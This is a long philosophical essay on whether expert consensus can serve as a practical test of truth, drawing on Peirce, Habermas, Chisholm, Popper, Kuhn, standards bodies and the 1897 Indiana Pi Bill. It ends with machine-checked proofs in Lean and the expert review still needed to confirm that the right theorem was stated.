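# Consensus as a practical test of truth when nothing can certify the answer

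## Truth, tests of truth and what it means to lack an oracle

A test of truth, or criterion, is a procedure for deciding which statements to accept as true, such as looking or proof. People tend to use consensus, roughly very wide agreement among those in a position to judge, when nobody can check the answer directly. Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that courts defer to scientific consensus when expert witnesses contradict each other. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes consensus statements to give authoritative answers to disputed questions.

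The true answer to whether breathing other people's tobacco smoke raises the risk of lung cancer depends on what smoke does to lungs, and it did so before anybody ran a study. Deciding which answer to accept is a separate matter. Nobody can watch a tumour begin and see its cause, so a person has to weigh population surveys, experiments on animals and cells, and perhaps the opinion of people who have read all of it. Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk, based on several kinds of seemingly robust study, all funded by tobacco companies. Even with that consensus, there would be a good chance that the conclusion was false.

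It is tempting to run the two questions together. The philosopher Brand Blanshard did so on purpose in 1939, with an argument that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*. Coherence with a body of beliefs, Blanshard held, is the test of truth. If truth consisted in matching objective facts, nothing would guarantee that a perfectly coherent body of beliefs matched them, and coherence would then be no test. So truth cannot consist in matching the facts. Nicholas Rescher replied, in effect, that the argument needs an infallible test. A good but fallible one can come apart from the truth now and then and still be worth using, much as a smoke alarm is a decent test for fire without being what fire consists in. The same reply covers consensus. Someone can hold that agreement is the best available way of deciding what to accept, and also that the facts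 owe nothing to it. (Charles Sanders Peirce and Jürgen Habermas wanted a closer tie between truth and agreement, which is a separate claim with its own problems.)

### The Indiana "Pi Bill"

In January 1897 Taylor Record, a member of the Indiana House of Representatives, introduced a bill to adopt "a new mathematical truth". E. J. Goodwin, a physician from Posey County, wrote it. He believed he had squared the circle, that is, found how to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle. Edington's *House Bill No. 246, Indiana State Legislature, 1897* reprints the text. The bill gives the ratio of diameter to circumference as five-fourths to four, which makes pi 3.2 instead of 3.14159…, and according to MathWorld's *Indiana Pi Bill* it also implies that the square root of 2 is 10/7. The bill is also inconsistent. Its first section equates a circle's area with the square of a quarter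 of the circumference, which makes pi 4 when combined with the ordinary rule that the area is a quarter of the circumference times the diameter.

The House sent the bill to its Committee on Canals, then to Education, and on February 5 passed it by 67 votes to 0. A week later the Senate postponed it indefinitely. Clarence Waldo, a Purdue mathematics professor who happened to be in the building for the House debate, later recalled that somebody had "properly coached" the senators that evening. (Edington found several errors in Waldo's account, which dates from about twenty years later.) If he was right, little of the coaching showed in what they said. According to the *Indianapolis Journal*, no senator who opposed the bill suggested that its mathematics was wrong, and all who spoke admitted they could not judge it. They objected that it was not a subject for legislation, and one said the Senate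 might as well try to legislate water to run uphill.

The Indiana bill, which Miller raises as the natural objection to settling truth by numbers, is a weaker objection to consensus than it looks. The Senate's agreement would have changed Indiana's law, and perhaps its schoolbooks, but not the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Still, the House's unanimous vote was poor evidence from the start. The 67 members had no competence in the matter and a reason to say yes, since Goodwin was offering the state free use of the discovery in its textbooks. The Senate's rejection was also poor evidence, although it was correct. Neither chamber polled mathematicians, who had already proved that the task was impossible. As Scientific American's *Indiana's House of Representatives Once Voted Unanimously to Change the Value of Pi* explains, the permitted constructions cannot produce a length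 of pi, and Goodwin got around this only by replacing pi with a simple fraction.

### How close a question comes to having an oracle

The legislators could have looked up the answer, but for many questions nobody can. Here, an oracle is a source that people can consult when they need to and whose answer they know is correct. Real cases fit this definition to varying degrees.

Arithmetic comes closest to having an oracle. If two people disagree about 389 times 47, either can redo the calculation, by a different method if they like, and find the error within a minute.

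The oracle for a weather forecast is the next day's weather, which comes too late to help a farmer decide tonight whether to bring in the hay. But the weather on past days forms an answer key, a set of known correct answers that anyone can use to score forecasters and decide whom to trust next time.

No single observation can establish the cause of a disease. To show that HIV causes AIDS, researchers combined different kinds of evidence. A determined critic can explain away each kind on its own, and a few scientists still reject the conclusion. Historical events are harder to verify in one respect, because nobody can observe them now. A witness on the bank could have settled whether Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BCE. A new document may turn up, but historians would then have to decide whether to believe it.

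Moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to kill animals for food, are the furthest from having an oracle. No later event will reveal the answer. People also disagree about what a correct answer would be correct about, and some deny that one exists, so it is hard even to describe the missing oracle.

The grading applies to particular questions rather than whole subjects. Divers can settle a historical question such as where a ship sank, while some problems in arithmetic have gone unsolved for centuries. The argument about consensus concerns contested questions, on which informed people disagree and no oracle is available.

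### The problem of the criterion

The words "know to be correct" in the definition of an oracle raise the question of how we know. If we use a second oracle to check the first, we need something else to check the second. The puzzle goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, and its best-known modern statement is *The Problem of the Criterion* by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), which borrows an example from Descartes. Sorting a pile of apples into good and bad is easy, because everyone can recognise the look, feel and taste of a good apple. Sorting beliefs into true and false requires a method, and some methods are bad. To find out whether a method is good, we have to see whether it picks out the true beliefs, which requires already knowing which beliefs are true.

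Chisholm puts this as two questions: (A) what do we know, and (B) how are we to decide, in any particular case, whether we know? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first, and Chisholm describes three ways of responding.

The sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. The "methodist" starts from an answer to B. John Locke and David Hume did this when they required a credible belief to derive from sense experience, then rejected whatever failed that test. The "particularist" starts from an answer to A. G. E. Moore would hold up a hand, say that he knew very well it was a hand, and add that any theory implying otherwise was wrong. The particularist then finds criteria by generalising from such cases.

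Chisholm sides with the particularists. He finds the methodist's opening rule sweeping and "completely arbitrary", and objects that Hume's version of it rejects genuine knowledge along with error, since a strict empiricist could not know that there are trees or houses. But he does not claim to have refuted his opponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* quotes his concession that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." Robert Amico thought this concession fatal, since it leaves no independent reason to prefer particularism. The sceptic is no better placed, because scepticism assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other. Later philosophers have tried a procedure called reflective equilibrium, adjusting particular judgements and general rules against each other until they cohere. The encyclopedia also recasts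 the two questions more generally, as which propositions are true and how we can tell, and stresses that they concern what to accept rather than the nature of truth.

Anyone who proposes consensus as a test of truth is offering an answer to B, and should explain how they arrived at it. Adopting the test without support would be methodism, which Chisholm criticised as arbitrary. A particularist would instead look at cases where the truth is already plain and check whether the agreed answer was correct. That can work for sums and forecasts, but a contested question, by definition, has no such cases of its own. The track record has to come from other questions, and someone then has to argue that it carries over. For instance, they might argue that because agreement proved reliable about chemistry, it is also some evidence about the causes of a disease. The need for this further argument is a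 real problem, but it isn't specific to consensus, because anyone who prefers to rely on private judgement needs one too.

### Consensus, and some things that resemble it

So far, "consensus" has meant little more than wide agreement. Flater notes in *Measuring social consensus* (2024) that organisations do not agree on how to define it. Technical standards bodies have thought about it harder than most, partly because American and European rules favour standards made by consensus, as Nottingham explains in *Consensus in Internet Standards* (2024).

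Two of the largest standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a definition of consensus, published in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, under *consensus* (2013). It requires general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to take account of all parties' views and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note to the definition, "Consensus need not imply unanimity." Under the 2026 ISO/IEC directives, the committee's leaders alone judge whether consensus exists. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but the objectors have no veto. If doubt remains about consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough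 to advance it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, goes further and distrusts counting altogether. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes a working group in which a hundred people support a protocol and a handful object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, however many people support the protocol. In the opposite case, a few active experts agree on a design and answer the objection of the one member who opposes it. That member then recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to post messages against the design. The chair asks whether they have anything new to add and gets no reply. The design can then still have "rough consensus", the IETF's term for a decision that goes forward over an objection the group has considered and answered, even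 with five people for it and a hundred against.

So a majority is not a consensus, and for the IETF even an overwhelming majority may fall short. Flater prefers a numerical rule, which a chair cannot fudge. With Y votes for a proposition and N against, calculate the share in favour, p = Y/(Y + N), and fix a threshold T, greater than one half and at most 1. There is a consensus for the proposition if p ≥ T, a consensus against it if p ≤ 1 − T, and no consensus in between. If there are too few votes for a quorum, the result is null. But the Indiana House vote had p = 1, the highest possible value, so a high level of agreement does not by itself show that a proposition is true.

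Compromise can look like consensus from outside. Resnick accepts that engineers may trade processor speed for lower power consumption. Compromise is a problem when two people each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal so that both proposals go through, or when a tired minority says "Forget it, do what you want". Nobody has answered the objections in either case. Nottingham mentions a related failure, "consensus by exhaustion", in which the people willing to sit through the longest argument get their way.

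Silence is harder to interpret, though some assemblies treat it as consent. Under Robert's Rules, a common manual of parliamentary procedure, a motion can pass because nobody speaks against it. Flater connects this with the Abilene paradox, in which a group adopts a plan that none of its members support. In guidance prepared by Josey, The Open Group, another standards body, tells its members not to treat silence as agreement. That advice seems right for any test of truth, since a person who says nothing may agree or may not have been listening.

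Engineers' consensus is about what to do, so we should be careful about borrowing it as a test of truth. Nottingham recalls that the group standardising HTTP/2, a protocol for delivering web pages, lacked the information to decide a few points and reached a consensus to abide by a coin flip. This was a sensible way to get a standard out, but it would be a poor way to find out what causes a disease. Someone who says "I can live with it" accepts a plan without indicating whether they believe a claim. On a question of fact, consensus has to mean very wide agreement among the relevant judges that the claim is true. This allows for a small dissenting minority, whereas unanimity leaves no dissent, or virtually none.

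### Scope and depth

Miller uses the term "scope" for how small the dissenting minority must be and who the relevant judges are. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker holds that there is no consensus while any dissent remains. Tucker doesn't expect all of humanity to agree, since some people deny the earth is round, but thinks it reasonable to expect complete agreement within a community of experts. Miller objects that somebody will always dissent in a large enough community. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, but it would be odd to conclude that science has no consensus on the point. For Miller, a consensus exists once institutions have built the view into their work and dissent has become marginal.

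Tucker's standard is clear, but under it a single dissenter can prevent a consensus. This gives the majority a reason to stop calling the dissenter an expert, which would make "all experts agree" true only because of who is counted. Miller's standard fits the way people talk about consensus, but money or prestige can also entrench a view and push its critics to the margins, so showing that a consensus exists does not show that anyone should trust it.

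Even counting how many experts agree takes judgement. Naomi Oreskes coded the abstracts of scientific papers returned by a search for "global climate change" and found none that were sceptical. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to remove the human reader with an algorithm that looks for clusters in citation networks, on the assumption that a citation signals agreement more often than disagreement. Bruggeman and colleagues replied that different clusters appear when someone separates the supportive citations from the critical ones, which again requires a human reader. Shwed and Bearman have disputed this criticism.

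The depth of a consensus depends on whether people agree for the same reasons. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science, separates "essential" consensus, in which a group decides together on shared standards of evidence and relevance, from "accidental" consensus, in which individuals arrive at the same belief for their own reasons. The standard example of accidental consensus is agreement among respondents to an opinion poll. They may understand the question differently, and a pollster can shift the level of agreement by rewording it. Fuller counts only essential consensus as genuine. Miller requires less than Fuller does, only a common formalism, a common scheme of what sorts of things exist, and common standards of evidence. Two physicists can share all three and work together happily while disagreeing about what their equations ultimately imply about reality.

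Miller's requirement looks closer to what a test of truth needs. People must at least be answering the same question, or they only happen to be using the same words. Beyond that, it is far from clear that deeper agreement is better. Judges who reach the same answer by separate, sound routes may give stronger evidence than judges who share every assumption, because shared assumptions would lead them to the same mistakes.

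The thesis to examine is that agreement among suitable judges is the only workable test of truth on a contested question, provided others can see how the judges came to agree.

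## Can agreement be what truth consists in?

If truth were a kind of agreement, consensus would need little defense as a test of it. People who reached the right kind of agreement on a contested question would have settled it, because their answer would not have to match anything else. Hardly any philosopher has believed that truth is simply agreement, and those who came close required the agreement to meet strict conditions.

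The argument from common consent, or *consensus gentium*, is much older and more modest. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, the Epicurean speaker argues that gods exist because every people believes in them without being taught to, and what everyone naturally believes must be true. He treats universal belief as a sign that gods exist, not as what makes them exist. Another speaker, Cotta, asks how anyone could know what every people believes.

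### Peirce and the final opinion

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce tied truth to agreement much more closely in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Peirce says we can explain a concept by asking what practical effects we expect the thing to have, because our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. For instance, calling a diamond hard means that most other substances will not scratch it.

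So what difference does it make for a belief to be true? Peirce's answer relies on the speed of light. One person works it out from the transits of Venus and the aberration of starlight, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods such as Fizeau's or Foucault's. Their results may differ at first, but they move together as each person improves the method. Peirce expects the same of any question that people investigate for long enough, and concludes that what we mean by the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to" by everyone who looks into the question. ("Fated" only means sure to happen.)

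The agreement has to come from as much investigation as the question needs, so agreement among people who cling to a belief or take it from an authority doesn't count. Peirce later dropped the suggestion that anyone would reach such agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), by 1901 he was writing of an "ideal limit" towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief.

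Peirce noticed an apparent contradiction in this view. Earlier in the 1878 essay he defines the real as whatever has its character independently of what anybody thinks, yet here he makes it depend on a final opinion. He replies that the real is independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general, and that nobody gets to choose what the final opinion will be.

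### Habermas and the ideal speech situation

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, cared more about how a discussion is conducted than how long it lasts. In the early 1970s he wrote that the "truth condition of propositions is the potential assent of all others". People can assent because they are frightened or misled, so he counted only the rational consensus they would reach in an "ideal speech situation".

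The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the four conditions that he later picked out as the most important:

- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- All participants have an equal voice.
- They are free to give their honest opinion, without deception or self-deception.
- Nothing in the process coerces them.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and nobody can certify that one has. Habermas came to describe them as what people must presuppose when they argue seriously. If someone turns out to have suppressed an argument, for example, the participants have a reason to distrust the result.

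### Lost facts and shared errors

Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, of which seven survive complete. Suppose that every copy of one of the others burned and that no record of its length remains. Scholars could investigate forever, under perfect conditions of discussion, without agreeing on how many lines it had. If truth is what they would finally agree on, no answer is true, even though the play had some number of lines.

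Peirce raises this objection himself, under the name of "buried secrets". He thinks it "unphilosophical" to suppose that a clear question would stay unanswered if people carried the investigation far enough. He points out that a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have said we could know what the stars are made of. Auguste Comte had declared in 1835 that nobody ever would. Peirce's view is good advice for a researcher tempted to give up, but it doesn't show that every fact leaves a trace.

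A defender could say instead that anyone who had counted the lines in Athens would have got a number that others could confirm. That is surely right, but they would have got it because the play had that many lines. The fact explains the agreement, so the fact can't consist in that agreement.

Shared error is a different problem. Both philosophers can dismiss the Indiana House's unanimous vote for a false value of pi, because the members neither investigated the matter nor discussed it competently. But on Peirce's account, even universal and permanent agreement can be false. He admits that humans might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as they exist, and the truth would still be whatever another species, with the ability and inclination to investigate, would eventually conclude.

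Habermas's conditions help less against honest error. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Ancient astronomers saw no shift, which gave them a respectable reason to think the earth stays put. The shift does occur, but nobody measured it until the 1830s. Greek astronomers could have debated the question sincerely, as equals and under no pressure, and still agreed on the wrong answer.

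The obvious fix is to require more evidence and more time, but we must then specify how much. If the requirement is definite, such as ten thousand years of work with good telescopes, we can imagine inquirers who meet it and are still wrong about something. If the requirement is "enough to get the answer right", they cannot be wrong, but only because the definition now uses the idea of truth, which it was supposed to explain.

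The American philosopher Hilary Putnam faced a related problem. In the 1980s he identified truth with what people would be warranted in asserting under ideal conditions. To know what those conditions are, or whether anyone has met them, a person would need a view from outside every human theory, which Putnam thought impossible. Judging by the theory they already held would be circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was part of why he moved in the mid-1990s to the view that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that obtain.

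The consensus theory also does badly when applied to itself. Philosophers do not agree that truth is agreement, so if actual agreement is the standard, the theory is not true. A defender of the ideal version can reply that philosophers would agree in the end, but must then explain what makes that claim true. If it is simply a fact about how they would behave, at least one truth does not consist in agreement. If it consists in a further agreement, that they would agree that they would agree, the same question arises about that agreement, and so on without end.

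### Was Peirce defining truth?

Cheryl Misak, a Canadian philosopher and one of Peirce's best-known defenders, thinks these objections wrongly assume that Peirce was trying to define truth. She considers it "pointless" to offer a definition. In her view, Peirce was giving a "pragmatic elucidation", an account of what people commit themselves to when they call something true. Heney (2022), in *Truth, pragmatic theory of*, quotes her description of this work as "exploring truth's role in assertion, belief, and inquiry". On her account, a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could, and someone who asserts it is expected to have reasons and to answer objections.

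The 1878 essay offers decent support for this. Peirce distinguishes three grades of clearness about an idea: familiarity with it, an abstract definition of it, and a grasp of its practical effects. He defines reality at the second grade, as independence from what anybody thinks, and brings in the final opinion only at the third. But he also writes that the reality of the real "does depend on the real fact" that investigation is destined to lead to a belief in it, which is hard to read as a remark about how people use a word. Misak's position may be better than Peirce's was in 1878.

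Misak's account handles the lost play better. Someone who asserts that the play had 1,400 lines is obliged to give reasons and can't, but it doesn't follow that the play had no definite length. The charge of circularity also loses its force, since Misak isn't defining truth.

The final opinion, however, is no use as a test. Misak concedes that if true beliefs are the ones that would survive indefinite inquiry, nobody can ever tell whether a particular belief is one of them. A person who has to decide today can look only at how a belief has fared so far and at who accepts it now.

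### Why Habermas changed his mind

Habermas soon saw the difficulties with his own theory, and he never allowed his main essay on it, from 1973, to appear in English. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, notes a "cautionary" use of "true", in which we can sensibly say that a claim may not be true however well people have justified it. That would be a contradiction if "true" meant "justified". At this stage he still explained the gap between truth and justification in terms of justification, as the difference between justifying a claim in our own context and in every context.

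Habermas's *Truth and Justification* (1999) went further. On the 2011 encyclopedia entry's reading, Habermas now holds that the objective world makes factual statements true, and that even an ideal consensus cannot take its place. People who cross a bridge act on the belief that it will hold. If it starts to sway, they may stop and argue about it, and engineers may run tests, but the bridge can fall whatever they agree on.

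Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, reports that Habermas had also accepted the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer's criticism that beliefs only an idealised discussion could justify are not knowledge humans can have. Ueda nevertheless reads the 1999 view as a revised consensus theory, in which a statement is true only if people actually agree that it is justified and their agreement as a whole reliably captures the objective world. Agreement is no longer enough for truth on either reading, but Ueda's seems worse than the realist one as a theory of truth. It still requires actual agreement, so the question of how long the lost play was would again have no true answer.

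### Where agreement does make the answer

Habermas kept his earlier account, based on agreement, for moral rightness because he thought moral norms do not describe objects that exist independently of people. If he was right, the question is which subjects depend on people in the way this account requires.

Conventions are the easiest case. In geometry, a path from A to B followed by a path from B to C "adds up" to the path from A to C. Peirce points out that this is a choice about what to call a sum, though "a convention with a good reason", because the same rule works for other quantities that have a direction and a size. How real velocities combine is a matter of physics, and close to the speed of light they don't follow that rule.

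The agreement that matters may also differ from what an opinion poll would measure. In 1955 more than four-fifths of Swedish voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to the right. The government made the switch anyway in 1967, and from then on the right was the correct side, because that was the rule in force and drivers followed it. People can even be wrong about their own conventions. Many English speakers insist that "they" can't refer to one person, but use it that way themselves. What the word can mean is settled by their shared practice, not by their opinion about that practice.

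In law, agreement can make some claims true but not others. A vote of the right body can make a bill law, so the Indiana Senate had a real decision to make. A jury's verdict can make a defendant legally guilty, but the jurors' agreement can't make it true that she fired the gun.

Morality is the disputed case. Habermas writes that rational acceptability "merely points to" the truth of factual statements but "makes a constructive contribution to the validity of moral norms". He considers a norm valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, how its general observance would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values. A rule that let factories empty their waste into a river would presumably fail this test, because the people downstream could not accept it.

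Habermas tried to derive this principle from the rules that anyone who argues must presuppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on Habermas, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works. He also wants an actual discussion among those affected, but comatose patients and animals cannot join one. This makes it awkward to use the theory to ask whether killing animals for food is wrong.

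The problem of the lost play also arises here. Is the waste rule wrong because the people downstream would reject it, or would they reject it because it poisons them? Habermas answers that moral insight involves both discovery and construction. That lets people respond to reasons, but if the reasons are good before anyone agrees, it is hard to say what the agreement adds. Still, a moral consensus has no equivalent of the bridge to prove it wrong, so it is far more plausible that agreement helps constitute the answer here than for the causes of a disease.

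### Rescher's case against demanding consensus

Nicholas Rescher, whose answer to Blanshard kept tests of truth apart from truth itself, did not think disagreement was a failure. Rescher (1995), in *Pluralism*, rejects both the relativism on which any opinion is as good as another and the idealised agreement that he found in Habermas and the political philosopher John Rawls. He wanted society to accept and accommodate its differences. Marsonet (2015), in *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism*, reports that Rescher considered it "both dangerous and misleading" to make social harmony depend on consensus. Presumably the danger is that people who believe they must agree in order to live together will see dissenters as a threat.

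Rescher's alternative is acquiescence. Two firms in binding arbitration can both abide by the award while one still thinks it mistaken. Their compliance is no evidence that the award was correct, just as the engineer's willingness to "live with" a design is no evidence that the design is correct.

Rescher also gives a reason to expect some disagreements to last. In *The Strife of Systems*, he argues that philosophers differ in their "cognitive values", their views about what is important, central or deserving of priority. He concludes that consensus in philosophy is not a realistic goal, and he doesn't count its absence as a defect. If he is right, two careful people could go through the same arguments and never agree. That would be a serious problem for a theory on which truth *is* the final agreement, since there might be none. For someone who uses agreement only as a test, it is an inconvenience,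 because the test sometimes gives no result, but one of the two people could still be right.

Peirce's example of the speed of light still works on this more modest view. Several people used quite different methods, and their figures converged. The natural explanation is that light has a definite speed and they were all measuring it. But this explanation works only if light had that speed before anyone agreed on the figure.

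## The practical argument for consensus, premise by premise

Someone who accepts that agreement doesn't make factual claims true can still defend it as a test, but the defence has to be practical. It runs like this:

1. On a contested question, no procedure gives a verdict that everyone accepts as correct.
2. Every test, whether observation, experiment or proof, yields a public result only when people judge that somebody carried it out properly.
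3. People who must act together need one public answer.
4. Where several judges are similarly qualified, combining their judgements is better founded than picking one of them.

Therefore, the working test of truth on a contested question is the agreement of qualified judges.

Each premise is partly right but needs qualification. Even if all of them were true as stated, they would not fully support the conclusion.

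### Answers that arrive late

Premise 1 seems to hold for any question that is still contested, because an available oracle would have settled it, but an oracle may become available later. In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley argued from Newton's theory of gravity that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, which would return in 1758. Halley died in 1742. On Christmas night 1758 Johann Palitzsch, a Saxon farmer and amateur astronomer, saw the comet. A survey of astronomers might have been the best guide anyone had in 1740, but by 1759 the comet's return had made one unnecessary.

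On questions like this, consensus is a stopgap until something can certify the answer, and people can sometimes get that answer sooner. For example, doctors who disagree about a drug can often agree to run a trial and agree, before seeing the data, which results would count against each side.

Replication resembles another late oracle, since a real effect should appear again when somebody else repeats the experiment, but someone has to judge whether the repeat is the same experiment. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97 per cent of the originals but appeared in only 36 per cent of the repeats. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected the next year that some of the repeats were not faithful. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences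 of military service, and the repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a harder version of the problem in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. A good detector is one that finds the waves if they are there, so the physicists seemed to need to know whether the waves were there before they could tell which detectors to trust. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Physicists can sometimes escape it by feeding a known signal into a detector and seeing whether it registers, but they still have to agree that the artificial signal is enough like the real one.

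### Popper's jury

Collins's example supports premise 2, that a test cannot publicly settle a question until people accept that it was done properly. The best-known argument for this premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in the 1930s). Popper held that no number of observations can prove a general theory such as "all swans are white", but that a single observation of a black swan can refute it. To refute the theory this way, however, scientists have to accept a statement such as "there is a black swan on this lake", which Popper called a basic statement.

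The basic statement needs justifying too. Someone can check that the bird is a swan and that nobody has dyed it, but those checks produce further statements, which need checks of their own. Popper thought that seeing the swan may cause a person to accept the statement but can't justify it, because only another statement can do that. So scientists decide to stop when they reach a statement that they can all be expected to accept, or all to reject, and they go on testing if that expectation proves wrong. Popper thought that if observers could no longer agree even on statements like these, science would collapse into a new "Babel of Tongues".

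Popper compared the decision to accept a basic statement to a jury's verdict. A jury answers a question of fact, under rules about what it may hear and how it must deliberate. It doesn't have to derive its verdict from anything, although a lawyer can attack the verdict by showing that the court broke the rules. The judge then applies the law to the facts as the jury found them, and does have to give reasons. Popper compared this to applying a theory to a basic statement.

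Popper's argument supports consensus less than it might seem to. His investigators agree about the bird, and their agreed statement can then refute a theory they all believe. The practical argument, however, draws a conclusion about agreement on the contested claim itself, and Popper would have been appalled by the idea of polling scientists on that claim.

### Kuhn and "mob psychology"

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, argued that scientists normally work within a "paradigm", a body of admired achievements from which they learn which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. In a scientific revolution, they have to choose between two paradigms, and each side argues from its own standards. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, could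 explain why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained it. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained why metals gain weight when they burn but did not explain the resemblance. Whether that was a serious loss depended on what a chemist thought chemistry was for. Kuhn concluded that in such a choice "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied in 1970 that this made scientific revolutions "a matter for mob psychology". If scientists have no standard beyond their own agreement, they cannot be wrong to agree, and a sect that converts everybody is as well founded as a science. Lakatos proposed comparing whole research programmes over time. He called a programme progressive if it predicted new facts that observers then found, and degenerating if its supporters only patched it up after each surprise. Halley's comet was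 one of his examples of progress.

Kuhn thought Lakatos had misread him, and said that scientists do have reasons for choosing a theory. They want theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. But two scientists can share all these values and weigh them differently, so the values alone don't settle the choice. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't explain why the community's assent should decide the question rather than just mark the end of the debate.

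A better answer to Lakatos is that accepting evidence is different from the evidence itself. When a nurse reads 39 degrees off a thermometer and a colleague checks the reading, their agreement puts the number on the patient's chart, but the number is evidence of fever because of how the thermometer responds to heat. A nurse working alone also has to decide that she has read the thermometer correctly, and nobody would conclude that her decision is the evidence of fever.

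Every public test includes a step at which people agree, but it doesn't follow that the agreement is the test. This distinction also lets us tell a laboratory from a mob, even when both are unanimous, by asking what would have changed each group's answer. If light had been slower, the people measuring it would have reported a lower figure.

### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), argues that even mathematics works by winning people over, though it ought to be the worst case for premise 2 because a valid proof seems to leave nothing to opinion. Mathematicians could in principle write formal proofs, in which each tiny step follows from the last by a fixed rule, but almost nobody does. One theorist estimated that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand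 pages, even taking set theory and elementary analysis for granted.

On their account, a mathematician instead explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it believable, she circulates a draft and then submits a paper to referees. Readers who accept the result put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. Confidence grows with each stage, but most theorems never get far. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that his fellow mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored.

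The process makes mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs. Each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues conclude that mathematicians' errors "are corrected, not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians."

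This is a good description of how mathematicians come to believe theorems, but Kempe's case counts against treating their belief as the final standard. The flaw that Heawood found had been in the proof for all eleven years. The social process helped by keeping people reading the proof, so that eventually one of them noticed.

### What a proof checker leaves to agreement

De Millo and colleagues really opposed program verification, the attempt to prove by long formal deductions that software does what it should. They argued that nobody could read such a deduction, discuss it or build on it, so people would have to believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all. Their argument did not account for machines that could read these deductions for people.

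Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean's developers (2026), the team made only minor corrections and finished checking the proof without fully understanding it. Advances in AI have since made such checking routine. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

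Such a checker is very nearly an oracle for whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether the theorem entered is the one the user had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Typed into Lean in the obvious way, the statement also covers zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Luckily, nobody could prove this version, but a mistake that made a statement too weak would make it easier to prove.

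A Lean expert can spot the problem with zero at a glance, but other statements are much longer. In the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Xena also reports that of the 290 or so results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

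Later that month OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces between elementary particles, but nobody had shown that one was mathematically well defined. The proof still went to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer check settles whether the proof is valid, but the committee had to judge "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues describe comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

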